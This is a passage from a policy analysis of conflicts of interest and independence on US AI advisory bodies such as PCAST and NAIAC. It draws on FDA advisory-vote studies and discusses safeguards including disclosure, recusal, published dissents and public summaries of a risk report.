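Earlier councils had far more academics. Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* counts 19 academic researchers among the 28 members under President Biden, and seven among 13 in Trump's first term. Every other council since 2001 had at least 10. Taylor adds that company seats, which used to go mostly to heads of research and chief technology officers, now go mostly to chief executives. A head of research is more likely than a chief executive to notice that a test measured the wrong thing.

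The council also has no biologist, although biosecurity is one of the three subjects of its risk report. Trump can still fill up to 10 seats, and his order lets the council set up technical advisory groups, so this gap would be easy to fix. The executives are unlikely to write the report themselves. According to Scientific American, subcommittees do most of PCAST's work, and staff from the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a federally funded research centre, largely prepare its reports. But the members still decide whether to approve the reports.

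Bondi's appointment gives some idea of the co-chairs' priorities. According to the Miami Herald, her job includes coordinating between government officials and the council's technology executives. MLex's *Former US AI czar welcomes Pam Bondi to presidential tech council* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that winning the AI race also means "clearing bureaucratic hurdles thrown up by state legislatures". State laws on frontier AI include incident reporting rules in California and New York, which a fair report on AI risk would have to consider on their merits.

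### Experts and representatives

Federal ethics rules treat committee members who serve as experts differently from those who serve as representatives. An expert gives a personal judgement and normally becomes a "special government employee", who works for the government for no more than 130 days a year, often without pay. A representative speaks for an outside group, such as a union or an industry, and does not become a federal employee.

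Experts must disclose their finances to the government, usually on a confidential form. A criminal law also bars them from working on a government matter that would affect their own finances or their employer's. Neither rule applies to representatives, because they are expected to argue for their side.

The conflict-of-interest rules for experts let people with financial ties to AI companies do much of a committee's work. The criminal law covers only matters that focus on particular parties or on a small, identifiable group, so an expert who owns AI shares can still discuss general national AI policy. An exemption also lets committee experts work on matters that affect their employer only as one company among many in its industry, though it doesn't cover shares they own in that employer. The official who appoints an expert can also waive a conflict if the government's need for that person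 outweighs it.

PCAST's members have normally served as experts. If Zuckerberg does too, he could probably join a general discussion of cyberattacks. But he would probably need a waiver to work on a recommendation for new duties on half a dozen frontier developers, because it concerns a small group that includes Meta, and he owns a large share of the company.

NAIAC's chair, Miriam Vogel, told an audience at Brookings (2023) that its members were "appointed each in our individual capacity". That description is awkward for a member such as Victoria Espinel, whose paid job was to speak for software companies as head of their trade association. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found the opposite problem at some agencies, which had appointed people as representatives when they wanted expert opinions, so the conflict-of-interest rules did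 not cover those people.

### Does membership change the advice?

The best evidence comes from medicine. Members of the committees that advise the Food and Drug Administration vote on particular drugs and declare their ties to the companies involved, so researchers can compare the ties with the votes.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Lurie et al., 2006) covers 221 meetings of FDA drug advisory committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voter had declared a conflict, but only 1% of committee members had stepped aside. Without the conflicted voters, most votes on particular drugs would have been less favourable to the drug, but no outcome would have changed. Lurie worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that often criticises drug companies, so the team is unlikely to have played down the effect.

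Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) examined the votes of nearly 1,400 committee members from 1997 to 2011. Members with financial ties only to the drug's maker had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for the drug as members without ties. The odds were about five times as high for members who sat on the maker's advisory board and no competitor's. If a member without ties had a 60% chance of voting yes, these figures would imply chances of roughly 69% and 88%. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors showed no clear bias.

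These studies can't prove that the money changed anyone's mind, since a company may hire doctors who already like its drug. They may also make PCAST's mix of rival companies look safer than it is. Ties to several drug companies may cancel out because one drug's approval can hurt a competitor, but weak safety rules could save every AI developer money.

NAIAC's own record is harder to interpret. In April 2023 four of its 26 members added a separate statement, *Member Perspective* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023), to its first annual report. They supported many of the report's recommendations but thought the committee was concentrating too much on immediate needs, and they wanted it to base its work on people's rights. The four worked for a research institute, a start-up, a law school and the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation.

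That October, the same four published *Implementing the NIST AI RMF With a Rights-Respecting Approach* (2023), with a disclaimer that it did not represent the full committee. President Biden's order, signed later that month, matched their main idea better than it matched several of the majority's recommendations.

The May 2024 safety document contains no separate statements from members, so readers can't tell who doubted that catastrophic risks were "largely speculative". Some probably did, since the committee included Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and several critics of the industry. Four of the six people who contributed to the text worked for companies, but the two witnesses it cited for the phrase were academics. Clark had also belonged to the group that wrote the committee's more alarming 2023 paper on future risks. NAIAC's history therefore doesn't support a simple theory that company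 employees play down danger and outsiders play it up. A large developer might also benefit from talk of danger if it leads to rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

Industry membership doesn't have to make advice vague either. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which got 19 recommendations into a single defence act. Its 15 members also included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, among them Catz, who now sits on PCAST. The commission's advice was specific, but it included a call for much more federal spending on AI, which would probably help all four companies. The harder test for such a committee is whether it will recommend something that its members' companies would have to pay for.

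### Pressure from the White House

The government might close a committee that displeases it. The second Trump administration has closed more than 100 science-focused committees, according to a count by the journal *Nature* cited in Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, an NPR report. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counts 150 closures at science agencies in 2025 alone. The two counts probably use different definitions of a science committee.

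The White House said the committees were "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective". That may be true of some, and NASA says it merged several of its own into one. But the administration closed a 14-member committee on long COVID before its first meeting, so officials had no record to judge whether it was effective.

Independent committees sometimes stop officials from making mistakes. Juan Meza, a mathematician at the University of California, Merced, told NPR that a committee had advised the Energy Department against an investment in supercomputers. The department's leaders reluctantly agreed, and Meza thinks the committee's independence made it easier to say no. This is one person's recollection, but industry executives might have found the same advice hard to give, since some of their companies sell computers.

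The government's own AI testers face a related problem. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. CAISSI is one of the few places where an advisory committee could get test results that don't come from the companies.

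Critics told the news agency that the administration might change or tone down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, objected more broadly to putting intelligence and defence officials in charge of AI risk. He argued that this treats model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, and overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

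No one has shown that the White House altered any of the centre's findings, and an informal reporting line might be little more than regular phone calls. But the centre has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders would have no way to notice a change. In car safety, by contrast, federal researchers publish their crash-test results, which makes it difficult for an official to quietly improve a manufacturer's score.

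There is also a serious argument for being close to the President. Some people told the Associated Press that it could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. PCAST has a request from the White House, even though Trump could dissolve it at any time. A statute protects NAIAC, but it has no visible work. Jordan Tama's study of national security commissions also found that commissions created by the executive branch led to reform more often than those created by Congress.

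The argument about money is weaker. The President's request to raise CAISI's budget to $27 million came months before the news of the reporting line, so the centre didn't need the new arrangement to get his support. Britain's AISI belongs to a government department but publishes many of its results, so a testing body can be close to the government and still speak publicly. Reporting to the White House would be less worrying if CAISI could also publish without the White House's permission.

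### Which safeguards would help?

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. The financial forms that experts file are mostly confidential, so R&D World had to piece together the PCAST members' interests from company filings and lists of billionaires. Congress has struggled to get even basic information. Representative Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, complained in a letter that there was no recent public record of the council's progress or membership. PCAST could add a page to its risk report listing each member's employer, large AI investments and research funding from AI companies.

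But disclosure mainly helps readers who know how to use it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guesses were too high. When they had to disclose this, they suggested even higher values, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The volunteers did not discount the advice enough.

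*Recusal*, where a member steps aside from a decision, works well for narrow questions. For example, Zuckerberg should not vote on a finding about an incident at Meta. Recusal works badly for general questions about AI, because PCAST might be left with only Martinis, Bondi and perhaps one or two others if everyone with a stake in AI stepped aside.

A better approach is to let company employees give evidence while people without a stake write the findings. NAIAC did part of this in March 2024, when it heard OpenAI and DeepMind staff as witnesses. PCAST could have the findings drafted by a technical group of biologists, security specialists and university researchers who hold no AI company shares and receive no money from developers. It should also take evidence from consumer protection and civil liberties groups, which the Super Intelligence Force has promised to consult, according to NDTV.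 FACA's open-meeting rules generally don't apply to subcommittees, so PCAST would have to choose to publish the group's draft and the names of its members.

This arrangement has drawbacks. Company employees may be less candid as witnesses than as members, and may say only what their employers allow. Trump might also pay less attention to a report that he doesn't associate with executives he admires. PCAST could reduce this risk by having the full council vote on the draft and publicly explain any changes it makes to the findings.

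*Published dissents* would make those votes more informative. The four NAIAC members' statement took almost no effort and gave officials a clear alternative to the majority's approach. When members can dissent, a committee also has less reason to weaken a finding until everyone can sign it. But some members may be reluctant to dissent. An executive whose company wants federal contracts or export licences has good reason not to embarrass the White House in print.

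*Fixed terms* protect committee members less than they seem to. NAIAC's members serve three-year terms and can serve a second, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024). The first members joined in 2022, so the committee can empty without anyone abolishing it if the Commerce Secretary doesn't reappoint or replace people. An official may also remove members before their terms end. KSL's *Health Secretary Kennedy adds 8 new members to key health committee* reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed an entire vaccine committee in 2025 and removed the leaders of a panel on preventive care in May 2026. The Supreme Court had affirmed his authority over that panel in 2025.

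*Statutory protection* is stronger but incomplete. According to FindLaw's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee*, the law exempts NAIAC from FACA's two-year expiry rule. Congress could also require a minimum number of meetings and give the committee its own small budget. It could appoint some of the members, as it did for the National Security Commission on AI, where legislators chose 12 of the 15. A health secretary or president would find it harder to replace the members of such a committee with loyal supporters. But legislators chose technology executives for that commission too, so congressional appointments would not solve company influence.

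A committee needs members with security clearances to judge how much AI could help someone make biological weapons, or to examine the NSA's tests. The order that created the present PCAST (published by GovInfo) lets its co-chairs, Sacks and Kratsios, request clearances for members and for people in its subcommittees and technical groups. This gives the co-chairs a lot of influence over who sees the evidence. A company executive with a clearance might also see secret test results for a rival's model. Sacks and Kratsios should therefore give priority to people without a stake in a frontier developer, and include at least one who is willing to disagree with the two men.

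A *public summary* matters most if the risk report is largely classified. The President's duty under FACA to respond covers only public reports, so the administration could ignore a classified one without explaining itself. The council should write the summary itself, before the White House reviews the report. The summary should include the main findings, how confident the members are in each, how many disagreed, and whether the evidence came from companies, government tests or independent researchers. Officials could still remove secrets, but they should mark each removal.
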